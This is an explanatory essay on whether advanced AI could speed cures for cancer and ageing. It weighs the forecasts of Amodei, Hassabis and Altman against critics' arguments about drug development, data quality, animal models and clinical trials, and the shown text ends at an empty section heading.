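# Whether AI can help cure cancer and ageing, and how that benefit is weighed against the risks of advanced AI

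## What curing cancer and ageing would mean, and how treatments reach patients

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) often give medicine as a main reason for building ever more capable systems. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in September 2025 that with ten gigawatts of computing power AI might "figure out how to cure cancer". Dario Amodei, who runs its rival Anthropic, has since conceded that the promise is "more a cliche than it is inspiring", and that only an actual cure will persuade people. An article in Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes both men and Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley with a mutation that gives her roughly a one in four chance of breast cancer. She would still "wait a little longer for a cure" if that let society approach the technology more carefully. They disagree about whether the medical promise justifies building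 such systems soon.

Amodei uses the term "powerful AI" for a system that outperforms Nobel-level experts in most fields, can act on its own and runs as very many copies at once. Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms all humans at almost every mental task. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as predicting the shapes of proteins or reading mammograms. Extinction risk is the probability that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans, and existential risk also covers permanent ruin short of extinction. Hardly anyone in the debate denies that AI can help medicine. People disagree about how much sooner the most capable systems would bring cures, how large the risk is, and whether a delay would reduce it.

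### What cancer is, and why it comes back

Cancer begins when genetic changes make one cell, or a few, grow and multiply too much. Cancer Research UK, in *What is cancer?*, counts more than 200 types, which can have little else in common. A few have a single cause that a drug can target. Chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, depends on one faulty gene in nearly all patients. Most tumours are more genetically varied, even within one patient. According to Mubin, Alnukhali and colleagues (2026), in *Multidimensional tumor heterogeneity and its role in therapeutic resistance*, 30 to 60% of the detectable mutations in solid tumours occur in only some parts of the tumour, so a single tissue sample can miss many of them.

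Tumours evolve much as bacteria do. Their cells make errors when copying DNA and so become different from one another, and a treatment that kills most of them leaves the survivors room to multiply. A tumour one centimetre across may contain up to a billion cells. If one in ten million resists a drug that kills all the others, about a hundred cells survive, far too few to show on a scan.

Resistance can also develop during treatment. *Tumor heterogeneity as a driver of drug resistance* (Da, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes cells that enter a reversible, drug-tolerant state under treatment, without any new mutation, and survive in it until more permanent changes arise. The tissue around a tumour can also protect it, for instance by keeping immune cells out. In colorectal cancer, blood tests can detect resistance mutations months before scans show the disease advancing. Doctors can combine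 drugs or switch between them, but a sequence of drugs can select for one form of resistance after another. Surgery cures many patients whose tumour has not spread, but Mubin and colleagues conclude that lasting remission remains the exception in most advanced solid cancers.

### Cure, remission and lower mortality

The National Cancer Institute's *Understanding Cancer Prognosis* defines a cure as having no trace of cancer after treatment and the cancer never coming back. Remission means only that the signs and symptoms have lessened or, in complete remission, disappeared. A few cancer cells can survive undetected for years, so doctors cannot tell a cured patient from one in long remission. Some doctors call patients cured after five years of complete remission because most cancers that return do so within that time.

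Researchers also use the word "cure" inconsistently. *Defining and modeling 'cure' in early-stage melanoma*, a review of studies on a skin cancer, found it used to mean that patients stay free of recurrence over a long follow-up, that a group's mortality rate has fallen back to that of the general population, or that every cancer cell has been destroyed, which doctors can seldom confirm. The mortality rate is the chance that a person of a given age dies within a year. Statisticians can see it return to normal in a group even when doctors can't promise a cure to any one member.

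Much real progress meets none of these definitions. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved daraxonrasib, a pill for advanced pancreatic cancer. It blocks a mutated protein that drives more than 90% of cases and that drug makers had long thought no drug could target. KPBS reported in *FDA approves landmark pancreatic cancer drug that's shown to improve survival* (2026) that the trial enrolled 500 patients whose cancer had stopped responding to earlier treatment. Median survival was 13.2 months with the pill and 6.7 months with chemotherapy. One oncologist called it "not a cure but a significant improvement".

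Cancer deaths can fall without better treatment, for example when fewer people smoke. Survival figures can improve even if nobody lives longer. If a test finds a tumour two years earlier but the patient dies on the same day as before, survival after diagnosis still rises by two years. Mortality rates do not have this flaw, so a lower death rate at each age is the most useful meaning of "curing cancer" for weighing the benefit in years of life.

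### Ageing

Ageing here means the rise of disease and death rates with age. In rich countries, an adult's mortality rate doubles roughly every eight years, a pattern that the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz described in 1825. The mortality rate at age x is about A·e^(bx), where A sets the level and b sets how fast the rate rises with age. Doubling every eight years corresponds to a b of about 0.087.

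"Curing ageing" can mean several different changes to how death rates rise with age. Medicine mostly treats the diseases of old age one by one, and each success removes only part of the total risk of death. A cure for every cancer would add fewer years of life than cancer's share of deaths might suggest, because rates of heart disease, dementia and infections would still rise with age.

Slowing ageing means that mortality rises more slowly with age. If a woman's mortality rate doubled every 16 years from the age of 50, instead of every eight, her risk of dying within the year would be four times as high at 82 as at 50, instead of 16 times. Reversing ageing means returning a person to the mortality rate of a younger age. A treatment that gave a 70-year-old woman the mortality rate of a 54-year-old would cut her risk of dying that year by three quarters, even if she then aged at the usual speed.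 Regulators have not approved any drug that slows or reverses ageing in people.

### One drug from target to patient

Chronic myeloid leukaemia was usually fatal until the drug imatinib. *From fatal disease to functional cure* (Hochhaus, Talpaz and colleagues, 2026) traces the drug's history back to 1960, when Peter Nowell and David Hungerford noticed an abnormally short chromosome in patients' cells. In 1973 Janet Rowley showed that two chromosomes had exchanged pieces. Later work showed that the exchange fuses two genes, and that the fused gene produces an enzyme that is always active and drives cells to multiply. Many researchers still doubted that this caused the disease until 1990, when experiments showed that the fused gene alone was enough to give mice leukaemia. It had taken thirty years to establish the enzyme as a target, meaning a molecule in the body for a drug to act on.

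Meanwhile, a team at Ciba-Geigy, now part of Novartis, had begun looking for drugs that block enzymes of this type. It found a starting compound among thousands, then tested hundreds of variants to find one that would block the leukaemia enzyme and leave most others alone. One chemical addition made the compound soluble enough to work as a pill. In laboratory dishes and in animals, the compound killed cells that carried the fused gene and spared matching cells that did not.

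Human trials of imatinib began in June 1998. Phase 1, which tests safety and dose, enrolled 83 patients, and blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 who took the higher doses. Phase 2, which looks for signs that a drug works, confirmed the effect. The FDA approved the drug in May 2001 after a review of less than three months, a record at the time, and before the results of Phase 3, the large comparison that normally precedes approval. The Phase 3 trial had enrolled its 1,000 patients in only seven months. After a median of 19 months, cells with the abnormal chromosome had disappeared in 73.8% of the patients on imatinib and in 8.5% of those on the older treatment.

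Few drugs have had conditions as favourable as imatinib's, but resistance still appeared. Researchers have found more than 100 mutations in its target that weaken the drug's binding, though newer drugs overcome most of them. Ten-year survival with chronic myeloid leukaemia used to be 10 to 20%, and is now 92% of the rate for people without the disease. But only about half of the patients who respond well enough to try stopping treatment stay in remission without it.

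### Typical times, odds and costs

Most drug candidates take longer than imatinib did and then fail. *Drug Development* (Sertkaya and Berger, 2024), a study for the US government, estimates averages across 13 areas of medicine. The last column of the table shows which steps are thinking and which are measuring or waiting.

| Step | Average length | Patients per trial | Share that move on | Kind of work |
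|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | 31.2 months | none | 68% | Thinking (target, molecule), then measuring in cells and animals |
| Phase 1 | 27.8 months | 51 | 60.2% | Measuring safety and dose |
| Phase 2 | 34.0 months | 235 | 35.9% | Measuring early signs of benefit |
| Phase 3 | 38.0 months | 630 | 65.5% | Recruiting, then measuring and waiting for outcomes |
| FDA review | 16.2 months | none | 88.3% | Reading, questions and answers |

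A drug that enters human trials has a 12.5% chance of approval, the product of the last four shares (0.602 × 0.359 × 0.655 × 0.883). Counted from the start of laboratory work, the chance is 8.5%, and for cancer drugs it is 4.1%, the lowest of any field. An October 2026 Reuters story on KSL's website also gives a figure of around 12% for drugs in trials, little changed in decades.

Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives a lower estimate of 6.7% for 2014 to 2023. Part of the gap is probably due to how the data are counted. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* explains that the data behind that figure treat each pairing of a drug with a disease separately, so a drug that fails in four diseases and succeeds in a fifth counts as four failures and one success.

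Most drugs that fail do so for biological reasons, chiefly because they do not work or are not safe in people. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) attributes 77% of failures to biology and the rest to commercial and other reasons. It collected published failure rates since 1963 and found decade averages between roughly 80 and 91%, with the 2010s no better than the 1960s. Several of its authors belong to organisations that promote alternatives to animal testing, so its case against animal tests deserves some caution. The failure rates, however, come from other people's studies and agree with the 12% figure.

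Failures also account for much of the cost. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* puts the average cost of developing one new drug at $172.7 million. Including the cost of failed candidates raises the average to $515.8 million, and adding the return investors could have earned elsewhere in the meantime raises it to $879.3 million. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) estimates a median of $708 million and a mean of $1.31 billion. The mean is higher because a few drugs are very expensive to develop.

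### Where the time goes

The three phases and the review in the table add up to 116 months, or almost ten years. Companies often start one phase before the previous one has finished, which shortens the total to about seven years with the overlaps that Sertkaya and Berger assume. The process has recently taken longer than that. IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers, found a median of ten years for 2025, up from 8.9 the year before, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026).

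Some of that time goes to enrolling patients and to pauses between trials, while companies decide and prepare. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that enrolment took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9, and that the pauses grew by three months. Better organisation could shorten both without any new science. Regulatory review can also be faster, as when the FDA approved daraxonrasib more than six months ahead of its target date.

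Better thinking would mostly improve a drug's odds of approval. If the share of drugs that pass Phase 2 rose from 35.9% to 70%, about 24% of the candidates entering trials would win approval, nearly twice the current share, but each successful drug's trials would take as long as before. *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs* (Roland, 2026) reports early signs of better odds at small companies that use AI, though only in Phase 1.

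How short a trial can be depends largely on its endpoint, the outcome it measures. When the endpoint is survival, researchers have to wait for deaths, which takes longer the better the drug works. A surrogate endpoint is an earlier sign that stands in for the final outcome. Imatinib's Phase 3 trial used a fall in the share of cells with the abnormal chromosome. Survival would have been a poor guide because most patients in the comparison group soon switched to imatinib, and after ten years 83.3% of the imatinib group and 78.8% of the comparison group were alive. But a surrogate needs evidence that it predicts survival, and gathering that evidence takes trials long enough to record both. The wait is longest for ageing treatments. Jacob Kimmel, who heads the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that there is no practical way to scale up measurements of lifespan even in other primates,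 most of which live much shorter lives than people do.

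## The case that powerful AI would compress decades of medical progress into years

Most of a drug's development time goes to measuring and waiting, so anyone who expects AI to bring cures quickly has to explain how more intelligence would help. Amodei (2024) makes the most detailed attempt in *Machines of Loving Grace*. His central guess is that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. Amodei, who worked in biology before AI, describes the essay's predictions as educated guesses about a world in which everything goes right.

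### Powerful AI and the returns to intelligence

Amodei counts the five to ten years from the arrival of powerful AI. He means AI that can do anything a person working remotely can do on a computer, and can work on a task for days or weeks, asking questions when it needs to. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment, order materials and tell people which experiments to run. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he wrote that it could be one to two years away, or considerably further.

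Amodei argues that powerful AI could not solve every scientific problem within days, because it would still have to build hardware and wait for experiments. He also rejects the view that extra intelligence would add very little because data and social obstacles already set the pace. He takes this objection seriously, and credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matt Yglesias with raising it, but he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very smart people would solve much faster, especially if they could act as well as analyse.

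To find a position in between, Amodei borrows the economic idea of marginal return, which is the gain from adding one more of something. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots does not help. He applies this idea to intelligence, asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and what runs short when intelligence is plentiful.

He lists five limits. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and experiments often have to run in sequence because each builds on the last. Data may be lacking, as in particle physics, where researchers have too few measurements to choose between their many theories. Some systems are too complex to predict. Small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system, so if they double every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend a forecast by only ten days. Human habits and institutions, including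 the legal requirements for clinical trials, also slow progress. The last limit is physical law, which intelligence cannot change.

He thinks speed, data and complexity matter most in biology, and that human institutions start to matter later, at the trial stage. Biologists have plenty of data, but little of it isolates one effect from the thousands of other things going on in a cell.

Most of these limits loosen with time. A clever researcher might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, or build an instrument that collects the missing data. Amodei therefore expects the limits to slow powerful AI heavily at first, then less as it finds ways around them. He thinks powerful AI would probably build better AI, but he expects this to speed up science less than one might imagine, because the smarter systems would meet the same limits. People who expect AI to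 far surpass the best human experts soon after that point find his view too cautious.

### Why a few discoveries matter so much

Amodei envisions powerful AI as a virtual biologist that designs experiments, directs people or robots to run them, and invents new ways of measuring. Many biologists doubt that AI will transform their field, because they think better analysis cannot make up for poor data. Amodei replies that they are thinking of AI as a tool for analysing data.

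He then argues that more than half of all progress in biology comes from a small number of major discoveries, which he estimates researchers make perhaps once a year. Most are tools or techniques with many uses. His examples include genome sequencing, the gene-editing method CRISPR, mRNA vaccines, and CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast with many more talented researchers, and that most other medical advances follow from these discoveries.

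He cites the history of these discoveries as evidence. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that they depend more on skill than on luck or long experiments. Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Successful projects often began as neglected side projects, so a lack of money was not the main obstacle. Most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so many copies of an AI could work on different ones at the same time.

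These observations suggest that intelligence helps researchers make discoveries in biology, but the tenfold figure is a guess. The observations also cover only ideas that worked, and measuring how much of biology is trial and error would require counting the equally clever ideas that failed in the laboratory. The leukaemia drug imatinib fits Amodei's account fairly well, since human trials took only three of the 41 years from the first clue to approval. It is hard to say how many of the other 38 years a smarter researcher could have saved, because confirming the target also required experiments on mice.

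At ten times the usual rate, 50 years of progress would take five years and 100 years would take ten. Amodei calls this the "compressed 21st century". He is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, because too many things would have to work the first time, including animal experiments and new laboratory equipment. If a treatment needs five year-long rounds of experiments, each depending on the one before, even a perfect researcher would need five years. A million copies of that researcher could develop thousands of treatments in the same five years, but could not finish any of them in one. Amodei can still be open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, because that leaves time for experiments that must be done in sequence.

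### His answer on clinical trials

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has significant side effects, so researchers need very large studies to tell whether it is worth taking. More effective drugs do allow smaller trials. A trial that compares survival in two equal groups must record about 31.4/(ln h)² deaths to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect, where h is the death rate on the new drug divided by the rate on the old one. That is about 630 deaths if the drug cuts the death rate by a fifth, and about 65 if it halves the rate. The time a trial takes falls less sharply than the number of deaths required, because deaths also come more slowly when a drug works well.

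His main example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID. Regulators approved them in nine months, and he thinks it arguably should have taken about two. If a very effective drug takes about a year from start to finish, and researchers test many drugs at once and need only a few attempts at each, the trials fit within five to ten years. He also blames bureaucracy for some of the delay.

The vaccine trials could be quicker than most because, during a pandemic, enough people catch the disease within months to show whether a vaccine works. A drug that prevents Alzheimer's might take many years to test. Imatinib is probably a better guide for cancer, and even its unusually quick approval came almost three years after the first human trial.

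Amodei hopes AI will also reduce the number of trials by producing animal models, cell models or simulations that better predict what happens in people. This would matter most for ageing, which takes decades to observe. He expects few obstacles once a drug is approved, because people generally use medicines that work. He contrasts this with nuclear power and supersonic flight, which worked technically but were never used as widely as they could have been.

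### What he expects for cancer and lifespan

Amodei lists what medicine might achieve in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. He says the list is not based on a rigorous method and will almost certainly be wrong in its details.

| Area | Forecast | What may remain difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Fast-evolving resistant strains, and access in poor countries |
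| Cancer | Falls of 95% or more in both new cases and deaths | Some rare cancers |
| Genetic disease | Prevention of most cases by embryo screening, and cures for most existing patients by gene editing | Diseases that affect a large share of the body's cells |
| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, perhaps by fairly simple means | Damage that patients already have |
| Mental illness | Cures for most conditions | Conditions rooted in the structure of the brain |
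| Lifespan | A doubling, to about 150 years | Knowing within the period that it has happened |

On cancer, he notes that death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. At that pace they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and would take 148 years to reach his figure of 95%. Part of the past decline came from people smoking less, which faster research cannot repeat. Reaching his figure would therefore take better treatments than the trend implies, and he is most excited about drugs that stop cancers when they first form. He also expects AI to make it affordable to fit treatment to the genome of each patient's tumour, which now takes a great deal of expert time.

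He again appeals to a trend to argue that lifespan could double to 150, since life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century. But that gain came mostly from preventing childhood deaths, as he acknowledges, and the next would have to come from slowing ageing. If the risk of death keeps doubling every eight years of adult life, living 75 years longer would require death rates about 660 times lower at every age.

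Amodei's biological evidence is more relevant. Some drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, and some turtles live for 200 years, so lifespan is not fixed across animals, but neither fact shows that a drug could extend human life to 150. He thinks the most important missing tool may be a reliable biomarker of ageing, a measurement that quickly shows whether a treatment is working and that a drug can't improve without slowing ageing. If people lived to 150, later advances might come soon enough for many people alive today to live as long as they want, though he sees no guarantee that biology allows it.

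### The versions held by Hassabis and Altman

Demis Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. His hopes rest on models of biology. In the interview *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Manyika and Hassabis, 2026), he reasons that most things in nature, including the behaviour of a cell, have a stable structure that evolved and survived, so a neural network should be able to learn the pattern behind it. With good enough models, researchers could test many ideas on a computer before trying any in a laboratory.

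Hassabis runs Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google that designs drugs this way. Fortune (2026) reported that he believes moving the work from the laboratory to simulation could make drug discovery 1,000 times more efficient. In April 2025 he told *60 Minutes* that designing a drug could take months or even weeks instead of years. When asked about ending all disease, he said he thought it was possible within the next decade or so, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Could Cure All Diseases In 10 Years*.

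Amodei expects AI to do all of a biologist's work, including experiments, while Hassabis hopes that models will replace many experiments. Replacing them would avoid the wait for cells and animals to grow, but the models need good data, and Amodei lists a lack of it among the main limits in biology. By the averages in the previous section, laboratory and animal work takes 31 of about 147 months of development, so removing all of it would shorten the process by only about a fifth. Larger gains would have to come from drugs that do better in trials.

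Altman's version of the case depends on the supply of computing power. In his September 2025 post "Abundant Intelligence", he wrote that AI might cure cancer if it stays on its expected path, and proposed factories that could add a gigawatt of AI capacity every week, according to Storyboard18's *Sam Altman says AI could one day cure cancer* (2025). More computing power would allow more copies of a capable system, or better systems. That would help only to the extent that medicine is held back by a lack of intelligence, a question Amodei tries to answer with his list of limits.

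Altman is also more reserved about ageing. In an October 2025 interview covered in Windows Central's *Forever seems like a long time*, he said he does not want to live forever, because he thinks progress requires death and new people. He would like a long healthy life and a short decline. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further in November 2026 and said that death could become a choice, according to Semana's *Brockman, presidente de OpenAI, sorprendió con declaración inesperada sobre la IA*.

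### How the promise changed in 2026

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said that Amodei's warnings about AI had helped fuel a public backlash, particularly against data centres. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Amodei replied on X that people distrust companies and governments in general, and that advertising would not change this. In the same post he called the cancer promise a cliché. He wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that they have not yet delivered on their big promises, and "that is totally on us" (quoted in Willison, 2026). *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he saw "early glimmers" of results in biology but vowed to make no empty promises in the meantime.

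CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* quotes an August post in which Amodei still expected it to be possible to cure most human disease in about five to ten years. His reasons are partly personal. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses* reports that his father died of hepatitis C only a few years before drugs that cure about 95% of patients became available.

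Amodei told investors in a video released on 10 November, ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, according to Financial Express' *Cancer, Alzheimer's will be relics of the past*. Kalinic's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'* compares this claim with the August post and includes responses from the drug industry. Dave Ricks, who runs the drug maker Eli Lilly, thought it would be amazing but was not likely. Amodei was more careful on 19 November, the day trading began, saying that AI could compress a century of progress into a decade but that results were still early and clinical trials still took time, according to Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety*.

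The promise in the video is bolder than the one in the essay. In 2024 Amodei called 7 to 12 years, or roughly 2031 to 2036, an aggressive timetable for his whole list, and he expected some rare cancers and existing Alzheimer's damage to remain. The line about relics keeps that timetable but omits the exceptions. He also had a commercial reason to sound confident nine days before the listing, though he had published much the same forecast two years earlier.

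People at OpenAI have also grown wary of the slogan. Fidji Simo, an adviser to the company, complained in August about people who assume that smarter models will lead directly to cures. Altman said in November that he hates the slogan as the standard answer. Brockman conceded that talk of cures had become commonplace in the field, but predicted real results in biology and health within 12 to 18 months.

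### What would show the forecasts wrong

The history of CRISPR is documented, but the tenfold speed-up, the one-year trials and the cures are forecasts. Testing them requires some agreement on when powerful AI arrived, but Amodei's definition sets no exact threshold.

The rate of discovery is the most direct test of his argument. If biologists now make about one major discovery a year, they should make about ten a year once they have powerful AI. Two or three a year would suggest that something other than intelligence was limiting them. His answer on trials would be wrong if very effective drugs still took most of a decade to reach patients, or if about one in eight drugs entering trials still won approval.

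Cancer death rates would have to fall by 26% a year to drop 95% in ten years, compared with about 2% a year now. The decline would probably start slowly, because researchers would first have to develop and test the new treatments. So a few years without much change would be only weak evidence against his prediction, but by the end of the decade national statistics would show clearly whether he was right.

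The lifespan forecast is much harder to check. Amodei concedes in a footnote that medicine might double the human lifespan within the period without anyone knowing yet, because nobody would have had time to reach 150. The best early sign would be sharply lower death rates among people in their seventies and eighties.

Some smaller claims can be tested sooner. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* reports that the company expected to begin its first human tests by the end of 2026. On 17 November, when it announced $5 billion in new funding, Isomorphic Labs (2026) still described its first programmes as heading towards trials. A delay of a few months would be little evidence about whether its models work, and starting a trial on time would not show that the drug helps patients. Brockman's deadline for "real results" falls between November 2027 and May 2028, but the phrase could mean anything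 from a promising early trial to an approved cure.

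## The case that more intelligence would not remove the main limits

Amodei expects powerful AI to find ways around most of the limits in biology. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned against the race to superintelligence, thinks he misjudges what medicine lacks. In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (2026), she argues that insufficient intelligence is not the main barrier. She thinks medicine already has more than enough brilliant scientists but lacks usable data, quick ways to test treatments and institutions that reward cures. When her father fell ill with the oesophageal cancer that killed him, about 20% of patients survived five years, and the figure is now 21.9%.

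Her broadest evidence, a comparison of the growth in medical knowledge with medical results, is also her weakest. By some estimates, the doubling time of medical knowledge fell from 50 years in the 1950s to 73 days by 2020, yet she describes cancer mortality and drug approvals as largely flat. But the age-adjusted US cancer death rate fell by about a third between 1991 and the early 2020s, or roughly 1.4% a year, which is slower than the 2% Amodei cites but far from flat. Having more papers is also not the same as reasoning better about them. She is more convincing on the individual limits, where experienced drug developers often agree with her. They are not hostile to AI. Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who writes the blog In the Pipeline, told the podcast The Chain that he likes the technology and only sounds negative compared with the wilder hype.

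### AlphaFold, mathematics and cancer

AlphaFold is the usual example of what AI can do for biology. It predicts the shape that a protein's chain of amino acids folds into, which a drug has to fit. Biologists spent half a century working out these shapes by experiment, and a doctoral student could spend years on a handful of proteins. From 1971 biologists stored the results in a shared database, so AlphaFold's developers had a large, clean set of chains paired with their shapes. They knew exactly what the system should produce, and they could check its predictions against shapes that other scientists had measured.

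In July 2021 DeepMind, the Google laboratory that built AlphaFold, released predicted shapes for every protein in the human body. A researcher writing for Cancer Research UK (2026) found that these predictions doubled the number of proteins that drug developers could hope to target.

There is no comparable database for cancer, and no single kind of cure to look for. A cure might be a pill for one of the 200 types and a living cell therapy for another, and only testing in patients can show whether it works. Transformer points out that AI could predict every protein's shape perfectly and still not explain why those proteins make a tumour spread.

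Kelsey Piper, a journalist at The Argument, argued at a debate in San Francisco reported by Slow Boring that language models are good at tasks whose answers someone can check, but that many tasks in cancer biology aren't like that. She expects cancer treatment to keep improving at roughly the rate of the last 40 years.

Mathematics is a good test of her argument because a proof needs no experiment. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the planar unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. By then AI had, within a year, helped solve more than 50 of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it has since settled some of the most famous open questions in the field. mukundk's *Eval Is All You Need* attributes this speed to quick checking, which lets a model test an attempt, correct it and try again.

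| | Protein shape | Mathematical proof | Cure for a cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples to learn from | Decades of measured shapes in one format | Centuries of proofs | Scattered records, tissue samples and papers of mixed quality |
| What counts as an answer | The position of each part of the protein | A proof or a counterexample | Any treatment that keeps patients free of the disease |
| How to check it | Compare it with a measured shape | Verify each step | Treat patients and follow them |
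| Time for one check | Moments, if someone has measured the shape | Often seconds | Years |

The wave of proofs fits Piper's argument because AI advanced fastest where results were easiest to check. A Phase 2 trial, by contrast, takes 34 months on average, so only three can run in sequence in ten years. But the proofs also count against Javorsky's remark about the oversupply of scientists. Mathematics had plenty of brilliant people too, and AI still found much that they had missed. It might do the same with biological data that researchers already have.

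Piper's distinction also applies within drug development. A laboratory can test fairly quickly whether a molecule binds to a protein, but only a trial can show whether blocking that protein helps anyone. According to ProMarket, AI investment has concentrated on designing molecules, although a shortage of molecules was never the main constraint. A practitioner interviewed in Asterisk's *AI After Drug Development* also says that interesting ideas are rarely scarce at the start, but testing each one is enormously expensive.

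### Why existing data may not contain the answer

Andy Grove, the former head of the chip maker Intel, once urged drug companies to learn from the pace of the semiconductor industry. Lowe replied that engineers had built chips from the ground up and understood their rules, whereas biology had evolved over billions of years. Kazimi (2026) retells the exchange in *Evolving Drug Discovery* and agrees with Lowe, though Kazimi runs a company that uses AI throughout its drug research.

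Javorsky adds that computers covering the whole Earth would take the age of the universe to simulate one person for a week. That rules out less than it seems to, because AlphaFold learned from examples without simulating every atom. But biologists have few good examples of how whole cells behave. The gut bacterium *E. coli* is the most studied microbe, yet hundreds of its roughly 4,400 protein-coding genes have no known function. McCarty notes in *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei's 2024 essay, that nobody can reliably predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in *E. coli* without testing it in the laboratory.

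Old data could help only if researchers can clean it up, and Lowe is not sure they can. Hospitals keep electronic records largely for billing. Laboratories often leave failed experiments unpublished, so a system trained on journals learns mainly from successes, some of them false. Suppose scientists test 100 ideas, ten of them right. With the usual statistical standards, they would confirm about eight of the ten, and four or five of the wrong ideas would pass by chance. If they publish only the positive results, more than a third of those will be wrong. Javorsky says as many as 70% of biomedical findings fail to replicate. A more intelligent system might notice which results conflict, but it would often need a new experiment to find out which one to believe.

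Some of the most useful data has never existed. A laboratory has to kill a cell to measure everything in it. When a tumour stops responding to a drug, doctors can compare tissue from before and after, but the two samples contain different cells, so doctors may not be able to tell whether the surviving cells were resistant all along or became resistant during treatment. These two possibilities could call for different drugs. Researchers can watch living cells evolve in a dish, but a dish has no immune system or blood supply.

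### Animals that mislead

Researchers use animal tests to choose which drugs to try in people, but the results are often misleading. In the Center for Humane Technology interview *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, Javorsky says that more than 90% of treatments that work in mice do nothing for patients.

In 2012 Jack Scannell, who studies the productivity of drug research, and his colleagues described "Eroom's law", named by reversing the "Moore" in Moore's law of computing. They found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, even though making and screening compounds had become far cheaper. To explain this decline, Scannell and Jim Bosley argued in 2016 that the quality of the drugs a company chooses depends much more on how well its tests predict results in people than on how many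 candidates it tests.

Suppose a company tests N candidate drugs in the laboratory and picks the one with the highest score. In a simple model, that drug's expected benefit is ρ × m(N). Here ρ is the correlation between a drug's laboratory score and its true benefit in patients, where 0 means the score is useless and 1 means it is perfect, and m(N) is the average top score among N random candidates, measured in standard deviations. For 100 candidates m is about 2.5, and for 10,000 it is about 3.85. If ρ is 0.3, testing 10,000 candidates instead of 100 raises the expected benefit from 0.75 to 1.16. Raising ρ to 0.46 would achieve the same with only 100 candidates.

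This weakens the hope that AI will cure diseases by proposing millions of molecules, but is more favourable to Amodei's hope that AI will produce models that predict human results. A modest improvement in prediction would help a great deal, but researchers need results from people to build and check such models.

### Why a good model may not be enough

Researchers have a good animal model for osteoporosis, which weakens the bones of many women after the menopause. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as these women do, and respond similarly to drugs. Teslo reports in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that 83.7% of Phase 3 trials in osteoporosis succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

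Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, blames the trials' endpoint, which is fractures. Fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a Phase 3 trial usually follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion. A new drug also has to improve on existing ones. If an older drug cuts fractures by 40% and a new one by 50%, a trial needs about 945 fractures to tell them apart, according to the formula in the previous section, compared with 65 to tell the new drug from a placebo. Scannell calls this the "better than the Beatles" problem, because a new song would be hard to sell if everyone already owned the Beatles' records and never tired of them.

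Long trials also affect which diseases companies try to cure, because patents keep running during trials. Teslo cites a 2015 analysis that compared blood cancers with solid tumours. Regulators accepted quick surrogate endpoints in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money than solid tumours. Each year saved in bringing a treatment to market raised investment by an estimated 7 to 23%. If AI supplied good drugs for every disease at once, companies would still favour the ones they could test quickly and leave ageing until last.

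Even a drug that is tested quickly may not find a market. AI helped researchers identify a promising antibiotic, halicin, in 2020, but patients still cannot get it. Javorsky attributes this to weak financial incentives. Doctors hold new antibiotics in reserve to slow the spread of resistance, so companies sell few of them. Only trials could show whether halicin works in patients, but better science would not fix the weak incentive to develop new antibiotics.

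### Amodei and Teslo on trials

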